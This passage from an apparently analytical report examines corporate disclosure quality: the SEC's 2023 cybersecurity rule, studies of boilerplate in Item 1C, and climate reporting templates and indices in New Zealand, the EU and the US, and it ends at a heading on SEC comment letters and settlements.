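That looks like drift toward boilerplate, but attackers may also have begun to target companies of all kinds, which would have made even careful warnings less predictive.

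The commissioners unanimously approved further guidance in 2018, though several thought it too weak. The guidance stressed internal procedures for reporting incidents to the people who write the filings. It also dealt with insiders who trade on news of a breach before the company discloses it.

In March 2022 the SEC proposed a binding rule and received 150 comment letters. Investor groups such as CalPERS complained that existing disclosures were scattered and unpredictable. The American Bar Association, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce warned that detailed descriptions of defences would help attackers. Other critics, including the New York Stock Exchange, feared that companies would design their security around the rule's list of topics instead of their own needs.

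Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023) explains that the commissioners adopted the rule in July 2023 by three votes to two, after making important changes in response to criticism. They dropped a plan to make companies report which directors had cybersecurity expertise, and they allowed companies to withhold technical details that could hamper their response to an incident. The SEC (2023) said the rule was meant to "enhance and standardize" disclosure. Cooley PubCo (2023) reports that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire and said that disclosure should be more "consistent, comparable, and decision-useful".

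### Item 1C and Form 8-K

The rule's two parts have different triggers and require different content. Deloitte's *Cybersecurity* describes the requirements, and AT&T's 2024 filings provide an example of each part.

| | Item 1C of the annual report | Item 1.05 of Form 8-K |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The end of the financial year | The company's judgement that an incident is material |
| Deadline | The same as for the annual report | Four business days after that judgement |
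| Contents | How the company manages cyber risk, and who oversees it | The incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects |
| Later updates | The next annual report | An amended report once missing facts are known |
| AT&T's text | A security chief leads a "large team of highly trained security professionals" | Intruders copied call and text records between 14 and 25 April |

Any large multinational could use AT&T's February description of its security team, but the July report about the call records could only have come from AT&T. The breach supplied facts that the form required AT&T to state, so the July report would have been more specific even if its drafters were no more candid than in February.

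AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, but it filed its report only twelve weeks later. The SEC's rule allows such gaps because the four-day deadline starts when the company judges the incident material, not when it discovers it. The US Attorney General can also postpone a report that would endanger national security or public safety, and in extraordinary circumstances the final extension can last up to 60 days, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*.

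### The first year of Item 1C

Haapamäki and Sihvonen began with 5,248 annual reports filed in 2024 and kept 3,440 after excluding those from funds, shell companies, similar entities and companies with too little financial data. The average Item 1C section had 739 words, and the middle half ranged from 516 to 925. Average bloat was 0.59, well below the 0.79 that other researchers found in management's discussion of the year's results. Average specificity was 0.05.

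Company size was one of the most consistent predictors. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words on average, compared with about 500 for those worth less than $10 million. The larger companies' sections were more specific but also more bloated. More profitable companies and more indebted ones also wrote longer, more specific and more bloated sections, and companies whose boards had a risk committee wrote longer, more specific ones. Sections were longer but no more specific when large investment institutions owned more of the company's shares. Companies' sections also resembled those of their closest competitors in length and specificity. Together, these factors explained only 16% to 18% of the variation.

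Having disclosed an earlier cyberattack made no measurable difference to what companies wrote. Their sections were about 1.4% longer than those of comparable companies, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a large difference in length is unlikely. Known weaknesses in a company's IT controls made no measurable difference either. According to the study's abstract, being a technology company also had no influence, but the detailed results show that technology companies wrote about 11% more, without being more specific.

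When cyber disclosure was voluntary, a breach was one of the strongest predictors of how much a company wrote. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the mandate set a minimum for every company, so breached companies no longer stand out. Investors therefore can't use the length or detail of a section to identify them. However, none of the three scores would capture a company rewriting its section to describe what it had repaired, so a human reader may still find some of that information.

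The rule did produce text on subjects that companies had barely covered. Haapamäki and Sihvonen trained a program to sort sentences by topic. About 76% of the cyber sentences in companies' risk factors described possible harm, mostly in general terms, and this hardly changed from 2022 to 2024. In Item 1C, the new section, 43% of the sentences described processes for managing risk, 20% the board's oversight and 13% the role of managers. The typical company kept its old warnings (26 sentences, against 25 the year before) and added 29 sentences in Item 1C. This suggests that companies wrote new text rather than just moving old text to a new heading, though sentences on a new subject can still be generic.

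### Fear of attackers or fear of lawsuits

The results only modestly support Haapamäki and Sihvonen's argument that companies may hold back detail as a security precaution. The average specificity of 0.05 is close to what Hope and colleagues found for risk factors in general, most of which would not help a hacker. The two teams used different software, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that worry about attackers made companies unusually guarded.

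Banks and utilities also wrote some of the longest and most specific sections. If fear of attackers were the main cause of vagueness, such obvious targets should have written some of the vaguest. They may be an exception because regulators already make them document their security, which would give them more to report.

The risk of lawsuits may matter more. Companies whose previous annual report contained more legal vocabulary, a rough sign of litigation risk, wrote shorter and less specific Item 1C sections. The effect was small. Each extra percentage point of legal terms went with about 4% fewer words. This is the opposite of the pattern in risk factor sections, probably because Item 1C describes what the company actually does, and a plaintiff can check each sentence against the facts after a breach.

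BakerHostetler's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* describes a ruling in the SEC's lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds over its statements about security. The judge dismissed the claim about the company's general public statements but let a claim about specific statements on passwords and access controls continue.

The four industry experts whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed attributed the generic text to both fear of litigation and the sensitivity of the information. Disclosing it could harm a company's competitive position as well as its security. Two of the four came from cybersecurity companies, so they know the subject well but may also see more need to keep defences secret than other people would.

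### What the largest companies reported

Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Overview* (2024) surveyed the first Item 1C sections of 97 companies in the S&P 100. They averaged 980 words, and the longest had 2,023. The law firm found significant variation between companies and attributes it to differences in their size, business and risks. Its figures show a good deal of agreement as well:

- All 97 described how they manage risks from outside suppliers.
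- 98% said that they used consultants, auditors or other outside helpers, though most did not name them.
- 96% described audits, drills or other exercises to test their readiness for an incident.
- 90% said that they had integrated cyber risk into their wider risk management.

These statements may all be true, since very large companies probably do run similar security programmes. But an investor who already knew that would learn little from reading them 97 times. A company's account of a drill becomes informative when it includes what went wrong.

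Even the name of a standard may give readers less information than it seems to. The cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, appeared in 51 of the sections. Companies described their programmes as "informed by" the framework or said they had "leveraged" it. Each mention raises the specificity score, but a company could ignore half of the framework and still truthfully describe its programme as informed by it.

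Companies' answers varied most on whether cyber threats had materially affected them or were reasonably likely to, which is probably the question investors care about most. Forty percent answered no in words close to the rule's own, and more than half of those qualified the answer by saying they were "not aware" of such effects or did "not believe" there were any. Another 38% followed the rule's wording about the past but changed or avoided the part about the future. The remaining 22% gave no direct answer in Item 1C, and most of them referred the reader to the risk factors. Much of this variation reflects how each lawyer chose to hedge, so it doesn't necessarily help investors compare risks.

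Although the rule requires neither disclosure, 26% of the companies said they had cyber insurance, and 14% said that some directors had security experience. The SEC had proposed requiring the second disclosure but dropped it. Gibson Dunn thinks the companies may have been responding to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors and asks about both points when it scores companies' governance. If so, fixed questions from a firm that scores the answers got companies to disclose facts that the SEC's open-ended wording had not.

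### Two readings of the investors' silence

Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested whether the market responded to the length, bloat and specificity of Item 1C, using the 1,204 annual reports that did not come out alongside earnings news. None of the three was significantly related to the size of the share-price movement over three days or to trading volume, even among companies with a known earlier breach.

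This test could easily have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that the results are compatible with a typical increase in specificity making price movements anything from a third of a percentage point smaller to a quarter of a point larger. Hope and colleagues found an effect of only 0.08 points for risk factors, with about twelve times as many reports. So a large response to more specific sections is unlikely, but one as small as Hope and colleagues found remains possible.

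The study also found that analysts' questions about cybersecurity did not increase noticeably more from 2023 to 2024 for American companies than for foreign companies outside the rule. It found no unusual investor interest in reports that companies had amended to add a missing Item 1C, but there were only 11 such reports.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer two explanations for the lack of investor reaction to Item 1C. One is a confirmatory channel, in which companies report the news in Form 8-K and use Item 1C to put their governance on record. The other is that investors find Item 1C uninformative. The researchers lean toward the first but say they cannot rule out the second.

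Their other findings make the first reading, that Item 1C confirmed what investors already knew, harder to accept for most companies. The topic analysis found that companies' earlier risk factors had said very little about oversight and processes, and only 32 of the 1,204 companies had filed an 8-K about a cyber incident in the previous year. Investors could have learned about a company's security from its managers or from ratings firms, but it is at least as likely that they found little in Item 1C that would change their view of the company.

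The experts thought the rule's main value was in making companies document how they govern security, which helps boards hold managers to account. Share prices would not reflect this benefit. The study did not test whether boards used the documents that way.

### Reactions to breaches, and too many reports

Investors react to breaches. Spanos and Angelis reviewed 45 studies in 2016 and found a significant fall in the company's share price in about three-quarters of cases, according to a summary by Haapamäki and Sihvonen. Older research found that thefts of confidential data caused falls, while website defacements usually did not. Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that share prices fell more sharply, and then recovered more strongly, when companies disclosed a breach on Form 8-K than when the news came out in other ways.

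A share price falls after a breach largely because the breach is expensive, and companies may use 8-Ks for their worst incidents, so the comparison does not show that companies write better 8-Ks than annual reports. It does show that 8-Ks have an advantage over standing disclosures. Under the 2023 rule, investors learn from even a badly written 8-K that something has happened which the company considers material.

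That advantage disappears if companies report incidents that aren't material, as many did in the first months. According to BakerHostetler, each of the first 18 filings under Item 1.05 said the company either had found no material effect on its finances and did not expect one, or was still assessing the effect. A cautious lawyer could reasonably prefer an unnecessary report to a late one, just as she would include an unnecessary risk factor.

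On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for cybersecurity incidents they had judged material. They could report others under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary news. He warned that reporting those other incidents under Item 1.05 could confuse investors and "dilute the value" of that item (quoted by Deloitte).

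Companies made only eight more initial filings under Item 1.05 by the end of the year, so the request probably had some effect. A restaurant company made the last of the 26 filings in December, after an attack disrupted online orders, and was the only one to say that an incident had materially affected both its operations and its financial condition. AT&T's report, one of the other 25, was specific about what the intruders took but did not say this.

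Excluding minor incidents makes each report more informative, but it also gives a company that wants to stay silent more reason to classify a breach as minor. BakerHostetler says that companies rehearsing for the rule often concluded that very few incidents would be material, with the usual exception being an outage of more than ten days. The weak point of event-triggered disclosure is that the company itself decides whether the event has occurred, and outsiders seldom see that decision.

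A breach can also make a standing disclosure more useful by giving investors something to compare it with. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a company's share price fell if its first annual report after a breach did not say more about cyber risk than the one before. Prices barely moved if the company had expanded the discussion as investors expected. The study looked at ordinary risk factors written before Item 1C existed. Haapamäki and Sihvonen's market test included only 32 recent 8-K filers, too few to tell whether investors now read Item 1C the same way.

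### Later years and proposals to cut the rule

Evidence from a single year can show that much of Item 1C was generic from the start, but not whether it has become more generic since. Finding that out would require comparing the same companies' sections from 2024 with those from 2025 and 2026, and knowing which companies had changed their security in between.

Such comparisons are now easier because companies must tag the parts of Item 1C so that software can find them, a requirement that began with reports for the 2024 financial year. One tag records, as true or false, whether cyber threats have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to. BakerHostetler notes that a true-or-false answer may be hard to reconcile with text that never gives a clear one.

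The rule may not last long enough to build much of a record. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow it. Free Writings reports that they argue Item 1C gives cybersecurity too much weight, because no other risk has its own prescriptive section. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same relief for foreign companies. If the requirements stay, the associations want a safe harbour for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. That might encourage companies to answer the question about likely future effects more openly, but it would do little for the rest of Item 1C, which mostly covers what a company does now.

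Keeping the details out of public view would also remove the security objection. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that the European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires documentation that companies don't publish. Officials could then read about an unrepaired weakness without revealing it to attackers, but investors would have to trust the officials to act on it.

Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists a milder proposal, to simplify what companies must say about their policies and oversight, so that the rule avoids "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". Anyone who raises that objection assumes that the rule changes what companies do. A company with no process for managing cyber risk must either admit it in Item 1C or set one up, and some have presumably done the latter. The rule could have that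 effect even if no investor read the section.

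## Templates and required numbers in climate reporting

Item 1C lets companies describe their cybersecurity in almost any words they like. Under many climate reporting rules, companies have less choice because they must all answer the same detailed questions and give some of the answers in tonnes or dollars.

### What a template can show

Suppose the drinks company fills in a climate template with fields for board oversight, emissions from its own boilers and vehicles, and the expected cost of water shortages. It writes, "The board oversees climate-related risks and receives regular updates," enters 4,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide for emissions, and leaves the cost of water shortages blank.

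The blank field is useful because it shows readers that the company either has no estimate or won't publish one. In a free-form report, the company could have skipped the subject without anyone noticing. The tonnage is also useful, because readers can compare it with a competitor's figure or with last year's. The sentence about the board fills its field but gives readers almost no information, since any company with a board could use it.

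It is hard to be vague when reporting a number. It is also hard to copy one, because two companies will report the same tonnage only by chance, and a company that used a competitor's figure would be making a false statement. But an emissions total can still mislead readers unless they know where the company drew the boundary. Climate rules commonly divide emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, Scope 2 mainly covers the generation of electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers its suppliers and customers. If the drinks company sold its lorries and hired a haulier, its Scope 1 figure would fall even though the same lorries made the same journeys. The furnace at Harlow Glass, which may emit more than the whole drinks company does, would not appear in the drinks company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 figures.

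Required numbers also depend on an agreed unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same for a brewery as for a bank, but there is no such unit for how well a board supervises climate risk. A regulator could require a count instead, such as the number of board meetings that discussed climate risk, but a company could raise that number without improving its supervision.

### Voluntary headings

Many of today's climate rules follow the recommendations that the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published in 2017. The recommendations fall under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The first three mostly call for prose. The recommendations were voluntary, so a company could publicly support them and still omit some of the disclosures. The TCFD disbanded in 2023, and the International Sustainability Standards Board took over monitoring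 what companies report.

*Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler et al., 2022) used a language model called ClimateBERT to analyse disclosures by companies that supported the TCFD. It concluded that their support was "mostly cheap talk" and that they chose to report mainly climate risks that were not material. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TCFD's own review also found gaps, with only 11% of the companies it examined in 2022 reporting a scenario analysis, an estimate of how the business would fare under different climate futures. When most companies omit an analysis that no rule requires, readers can infer little about any one company from the omission.

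### The cheap talk index

The ClimateBERT researchers then built a measure of vague promises using their model, which they had trained on about two million paragraphs from news stories, research abstracts and company reports. The model finds passages where a company describes a climate commitment or action and classifies each as specific or non-specific.

cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

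"We will cut our Scope 1 emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030" is specific, and "We are committed to a greener future" is not. If six of the drinks company's ten commitments are like the second, it scores 0.6. It could lower the score to 0.4 by adding five precise but trivial promises, such as using 3% less office paper by next June. The index doesn't measure whether a commitment is ambitious or whether the company keeps it, and it leaves out everything in the report that isn't a commitment.

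In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World stock index. They write in a summary for investors that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the period, while non-specific commitments increased by almost 80% relative to specific ones. At financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

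Companies' promises, at least, became more like boilerplate while few countries required detailed climate reports, so a mandate is unlikely to have been the main cause.

The researchers also tested whether companies involved in three climate initiatives made fewer vague commitments. They compared companies in the same industry and year and allowed for differences between countries.

| Initiative | How a company becomes involved | Difference in the index | With added financial controls |
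|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD | It declares support for the recommendations | +0.035 | +0.039 |
| Science Based Targets initiative | It announces an emissions target for outside experts to verify | −0.009 (not significant) | +0.001 (not significant) |
| Climate Action 100+ | A group of investors selects it and presses it to act | −0.063 | −0.036 |

The TCFD result weakened when the researchers used only the reports for 2017 to 2020, the years after the recommendations came out. The difference shrank to between 0.021 and 0.025 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The claim that supporting the TCFD did not make companies more specific is therefore safer than the claim that it made them vaguer. According to the summary for investors, setting a science-based target slightly reduced cheap talk a year later, but the lagged estimates in Bingler and colleagues' slides are indistinguishable from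 zero.

The result for Climate Action 100+ held in both periods. Companies cannot simply volunteer to be its targets, so self-selection by candid companies is a less likely explanation. But the investors choose heavy emitters, which may write more specifically for other reasons. Investor engagement could plausibly make disclosures more specific, because an investor in a meeting can reject a vague answer and ask again, whereas a company filling in a form can give the same answer and move on.

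Companies with higher scores on the index increased their total emissions faster from 2017 to 2020. The link was weaker for Scope 1 and 2 emissions alone, and there was no link over the whole period from 2010. Total emissions include Scope 3, which analysts often have to estimate, so this is modest support for the index as a warning sign.

### New Zealand's first mandatory reports

New Zealand passed the first law to make comprehensive TCFD-style reporting compulsory. It covers about 200 large listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers, and it took effect with reports for the 2023 financial year. The official standards use the TCFD's four headings.

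Gehricke and colleagues turned the standards into 58 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report explains which governing body is responsible for climate risks. A language model searched each report for the ten most relevant excerpts and answered each question from them. The researchers checked its answers for ten reports by hand and found more than 91% correct. A report's score is the percentage of questions answered yes.

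The average score was 38 for the 2022 financial year, when reporting was still voluntary, and 64 for 2023. Scores had already been rising by about 3.4 points a year, but a jump of 26 points is far above that trend. The improvement was uneven across the four headings:

| Heading | Voluntary reports, 2015–2022 | Mandatory reports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 27 | 96 |
| Risk management | 18 | 74 |
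| Strategy | 32 | 72 |
| Metrics and targets | 21 | 46 |

Companies nearly completed the section they could answer in prose from what they already knew. They did worst on metrics and targets, which Gehricke and colleagues consider the most useful part for readers. This is partly because the law let companies postpone the hardest items in the first year. About 64% used the exemption for Scope 3 emissions, and 81% used the exemption for the expected financial effects of climate change.

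Missing data seems to have been a bigger obstacle to climate reporting than concerns about confidentiality. Shortly before the first mandatory reports, researchers asked companies and investors what made reporting difficult. Of the 64 who answered, 52 named a lack of reliable and comparable data, and 17 named the risk of revealing commercially sensitive information. Missing data was also a problem for British companies preparing their modern slavery statements.

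The higher scores are much better evidence of an improvement in quantity than in quality, though Gehricke and colleagues describe them as showing both. A company would get the same yes on the question about the governing body for writing "The board is responsible for climate-related risks" as for a page on how the board had rejected a new factory because of flood risk. Scores were also almost certain to rise once the law made companies answer these particular questions, because companies had written their voluntary reports before 2023 for other purposes.

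### Vaguer promises in Europe

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) first applied to reports for the 2024 financial year. *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) studies the directive's effect on the companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of very large eurozone companies. It compares their sustainability reports for 2020 to 2023 with those for 2024.

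The median cheap talk index rose from 0.550 to 0.592, so about 59 of every 100 commitments by the typical company were vague, up from 55. The change is statistically clear but moderate. A randomly chosen 2024 report would score higher than a randomly chosen earlier one about two-thirds of the time.

The tone changed more. Before 2024, the typical report had roughly three sentences about climate opportunities for every two about climate risks. In 2024 the two were about equal. Bax and colleagues conclude that the directive made companies more open about risk but also encouraged formulaic promises. They caution that they had only one year of data under the directive and no control group, and that other events may explain part of the change.

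### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement probably comes mostly from the different measures. The New Zealand score measures whether a company answered a question, while the European index measures how vague its promises are. A company could answer a question about its climate targets by adding a vague pledge, which would raise both scores.

Like specificity, the index is a ratio, so it can get worse while readers get more information. Suppose a European company made 100 commitments in 2023, 55 vague and 45 specific. If it made 150 in 2024 and its index rose to 0.592, about 89 would be vague and 61 specific. Readers would have 16 more specific commitments, but also 34 more vague ones to read through. Bax and colleagues report that the companies wrote more about climate over the period, but they don't give counts of commitments, so this is only a possibility.

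The companies also differed in how much they had reported before. Many in New Zealand were reporting for the first time, so even a generic report was an improvement. The large European companies already published long reports, and an earlier EU directive had required some sustainability reporting from big companies, so they had less to gain from a list of questions. The New Zealand results partly fit this explanation. Ordinary listed companies improved sharply when the law took effect, while insurers, which had already been improving steadily, showed no significant jump.

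Timing explains less of the difference between the studies, because each covers only the first year of a mandate and early problems could have affected both. But Gehricke and colleagues accounted for the earlier upward trend in their scores, whereas Bax and colleagues only compared two periods. Vague commitments had been spreading among large companies since at least 2010, so some of the four-point rise in Europe might have happened without the directive.

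The two studies' findings about the initial effect of a template are compatible. The New Zealand law led companies to cover many more subjects, much as required topics did for modern slavery statements, but there is no good evidence yet that either mandate made the prose more specific. Neither study can show whether mandatory climate reports become boilerplate over time, because that would take several more years of filings.

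### Climate figures in the accounts

Companies also have to account for climate change in their financial statements, where they can rely less on vague promises. A carmaker's sustainability report might describe a coming ban on petrol engines in general terms, but its accounts should show whether the ban shortens the useful life of its engine factories, which would reduce reported profit.

*Climate disclosure in financial statements* (Müller, Ormazabal and colleagues, 2024) compared what 600 large European companies wrote about climate inside and outside their financial statements from 2018 to 2023. The average number of climate terms in the statements rose from 4 to 21, with most of the growth after the EU's securities regulator made the subject a priority in 2021. Companies more exposed to climate change wrote more about it in their financial statements. This pattern was weaker outside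 the statements, where even companies with little exposure wrote a great deal.

Text in the accounts was also more standardised than text outside them, but it focused more on specific risks. Standardised text can therefore still be useful, as Lang and Stice-Lawrence's work on annual reports suggested.

Companies that said more about climate in their accounts made fewer vague commitments elsewhere. Müller and colleagues suggest that publishing hard figures in one document may lead companies to use more careful language in another. The drinks company would find it awkward to promise "a full transition to clean energy" if its finance department had assumed in the accounts that its gas boilers would run until 2050. But the study found only an association, and a careful finance department might produce both good accounts and restrained promises. Auditors also check the accounts, so the study can't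 separate the effect of the numbers from that of the audit.

### Whether required emissions figures change conduct

A required figure can matter even if few investors read it. The drinks company has to measure emissions at each plant to report its total, and its managers may then notice that one plant emits far more per bottle than another.

Gehricke and colleagues summarise several studies of earlier, narrower mandates. Companies listed in London have had to report emissions since 2013, and Tang and Demeritt (2018) and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) both found that these companies' emissions fell afterwards. A US programme launched in 2009 also requires greenhouse gas reporting. Bauckloh and colleagues (2023) found that the companies it covered reduced their emission intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) but not their total emissions.

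The difference between those two results matters to anyone choosing which number to require. If the drinks company cuts its emissions per bottle by 10% and sells 15% more bottles, its total emissions rise by 3.5%. If the template required only emissions per bottle, the company would report an improvement.

Miller and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect among US insurers after a law made them disclose their fossil fuel investments. They cut those investments by 20% relative to insurers the law didn't cover, and the reduction lasted even after the government repealed the law. Selling shares is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so a regulator shouldn't expect a 20% fall in emissions from the same kind of rule.

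The evidence from New Zealand's fund managers is more mixed. After Parliament passed the reporting law in 2021, when managers already knew they would have to report, the carbon intensity of funds covered by the law rose relative to that of other funds. It fell after reporting became compulsory. One year of mandatory reports is too little to tell which change will last.

These studies examine what companies do, and a company can reduce its emissions without making its prose any less vague. But they suggest that requiring a number can be useful because producing it takes work, which writing a sentence about board oversight seldom does.

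### The SEC's unused template

The SEC's 2010 guidance on climate change gave American companies no template, and Müller and colleagues note that it dealt with risks outside the financial statements. S&P 500 companies wrote much less about climate in their accounts than European companies did, and the amount grew little from 2018 to 2023. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) examined the reports of 828 US-listed companies and found similar styles across industries and company sizes, which it attributes to imitation. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because the study looked at one report per company and sorted each into a few broad classes, such as "specific" or "general", that would make many reports look alike.

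The SEC proposed a climate rule in 2022 and adopted a reduced version in March 2024 by three votes to two. Supporters had argued that mandatory disclosure would make companies easier to compare, and opponents that it would bury investors in immaterial detail. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists what the rule would require, which includes both prose and numbers:

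| Subject | Form of the answer | Who would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of climate risks | Prose | Companies whose boards have such oversight, even if the risks are not material |
| Management of climate risks | Prose | Companies with a process for managing material risks |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, before subtracting offsets | Larger companies, if the emissions are material |
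| Internal carbon price | Price per tonne | Companies whose use of such a price is material |
| Severe weather | Costs and losses, in the accounts | Companies whose costs exceed set thresholds |

The rule addressed several ways a company could make its emissions look lower. A company would have to explain its method and the boundaries it used, so readers could learn that the drinks company had stopped counting emissions from its lorries. It could not subtract purchased offsets from its reported emissions, and an outside firm would eventually have to attest to the figures.

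But the materiality conditions would weaken the template's main advantage. If the drinks company left out its emissions, readers couldn't tell whether the figure was unimportant or the company had wrongly decided that it was. The question about the board had no such condition, so it would have been among the most widely answered in the United States. It also covered the subject on which New Zealand companies most easily scored well. Fixed thresholds in principle avoid the ambiguity about omitted figures, but Gehricke and colleagues cite research by Peters and Romi (2013) in which few companies complied with an SEC rule on environmental penalties that had one.

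The SEC suspended its climate disclosure rule before it took effect, so companies filed no reports under it, and nobody knows whether those reports would have been informative.

In its proposal to withdraw the rule, the SEC argues mainly that it had no legal authority to adopt it. It also says the rule is inconsistent with an approach based on what is material to each company, and it expects investors to keep getting climate information by asking for it. The materiality argument has some force against the prose requirements, which many companies could have met with the same few sentences. It is weaker against the emissions figures, because each company's tonnage is specific to that company.

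The evidence on the second argument is mixed. Companies' commitments grew vaguer over a decade of mostly voluntary reporting, but the companies that Climate Action 100+ pressed made more specific ones. Investors may well be able to get useful answers from companies they have the time and votes to press, but smaller companies get less of that attention.

Comments on the proposal closed on 3 August 2026, and the National Law Review's *SEC Climate Rule Rescission* (2026) described it as still pending two days later. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected a final vote later in the year. A federal appeals court has paused the case against the rule until the SEC finishes reconsidering it, and more litigation is likely. SEC officials said they would be "quite surprised" if nobody sued over a withdrawal, according to the Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden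 climate disclosure rules*.

Companies would still be liable for what they say about climate if the rule were withdrawn. The National Law Review points out that anti-fraud law covers climate statements in filings, on websites and in sustainability reports, and that companies would have to make more judgements about what to disclose and where. That could make the text vaguer. Robinson and colleagues (2025), cited by Gehricke and colleagues, found that when a company was sued over its environmental disclosures, similar companies responded by publishing less information that could be verified.

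## Regulatory review, penalties and audits

A required emissions figure is useful only if somebody acts when a company leaves it out or gets it wrong. Governments rely on officials who read what companies file, on penalties, and on outside auditors who check a company's claims against its records. Each can detect only some defects in a disclosure.

### Absence, falsehood and emptiness

Suppose the drinks company, which buys 70% of its bottles from Harlow Glass, has to describe its dependence on suppliers. The disclosure is absent if the company leaves the subject out, and false if it says it has many suppliers and could easily replace any of them. If it says it "depends on a limited number of suppliers", the disclosure is true but empty, because nearly any manufacturer could say the same. Boilerplate is usually empty in this way and seldom false.

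An official with a checklist can find missing disclosures in minutes if she knows which companies the rule covers. Finding false ones takes longer because somebody has to establish the facts. To object to an empty sentence, an official needs to know something about the business and decide how much detail is enough. Few laws set that amount, so a regulator that wanted to fine the drinks company for its sentence would struggle to name the rule the company had broken. Some laws do little even about missing disclosures. For example, no minister has ever gone to court over a missing statement under section 54.

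American securities law treats half-truths, which mislead by omission, much like false statements. The SEC has tried to use that principle against generic disclosures.

### From staff question to revised filing

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires SEC staff to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. Suppose a reviewer reads the drinks company's sentence about suppliers and sends a comment letter asking how much the company buys from its largest supplier. The company usually has ten business days to answer. It can amend the report, promise to add the figure next year, or argue that the figure isn't material. If the answer doesn't satisfy the reviewer, she sends another letter.

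Forvis Mazars' *SEC Comment Letter Trends* (2024) explains that the SEC publishes the letters no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. Other companies' lawyers can then read the SEC's questions and the company's answers.

Comment letters can address empty disclosures because the reviewer doesn't have to prove that the company broke a rule. She only has to ask a question that the company can't answer with a generic sentence. But she works mainly from public documents, so if the company has never mentioned Harlow Glass, its only bottle supplier, she has no particular reason to ask whether Harlow runs a single furnace.

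Contradictions within a filing are easier to see. Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks* describes a letter from SEC staff to a company that had reported a cyber incident under Item 1.05, the heading for material incidents. The company had said only that the incident was not reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances, so the staff asked whether it had judged the incident material. They did not question the delay in reporting it, which the US Department of Justice had twice approved.

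Forvis Mazars found that risk factors were the most common subject of comment letters to smaller and midsize companies in 2023, with 150 cases (37%), up from 129 (31%) the year before. But Cazier and colleagues' figures showed that fewer than one company in 20 receives such a letter in a typical year. Mayer Brown's *Fewer Comment Letters, Sharper Focus* describes a further decline in letters in 2025. Staff still asked some companies to say more about how they manage cybersecurity risk, and others to explain how particular regulations on AI or crypto assets might affect their business.

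### Companies that received no letter

The SEC sends so few letters that review can improve disclosure widely only if companies learn from letters addressed to others. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) tested this in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* by measuring how much companies that had received no letter changed their risk factor disclosures in the following year's report. These companies made larger changes if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or numerous peers.

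More editing could mean more copying, so Brown and colleagues also measured company-specific text by removing wording that is general or common to the industry. After the industry leader received a letter, companies without letters wrote more of this specific text. This is encouraging because the measure should mostly exclude a paragraph that every company copied from the leader's revised report. The companies that became more specific were also less likely to receive a comment on their new risk factors.

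The design doesn't entirely rule out the possibility that the companies would have become more specific without any letter. A new tariff, for example, might lead SEC staff to question the industry leader and also lead every other company in the industry to rewrite its risk factors. Companies may also publish a better report the following year and then repeat it for several years.

Cazier and colleagues found that companies whose wording resembled their peers' drew slightly fewer letters, which seems to support the opposite approach. Both results can be true, because a company can use the industry's usual sentences for most of its risks and add a few facts that apply only to itself, and a reviewer may find little to question in either.

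The evidence on cybersecurity letters comes from fewer companies. *Responses to SEC comment letters on cybersecurity disclosures* (Wang, Yen and Yoon, 2022) compared the recipients of 52 letters sent from 2011 to 2019 with similar companies that had received none, and found that the recipients changed their disclosures as the SEC had asked. *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters* cites Calderon and Gao (2022), who also found that companies changed their cyber risk disclosures after a letter. A change isn't always an improvement, since a company can answer a question about its security by adding another general warning.

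Wang and colleagues found that share prices fell around the days of the companies' responses. Investors may have learned something unwelcome, which would make the revised text informative. But the letters normally become public only weeks after the exchange ends, so this explanation works only if investors could see the responses on those days. A company that expects its share price to fall also has a reason to answer as narrowly as it can.

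Review also takes staff time that could go to checking accounts. Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020) found that when the SEC asked a company in a comment letter about its dealings with countries that sponsor terrorism, the agency was more likely to have missed an error in the company's accounts. They found no similar effect for letters about other risk factors, so asking about those doesn't seem to take staff away from checking accounts.

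### The October 2024 settlements

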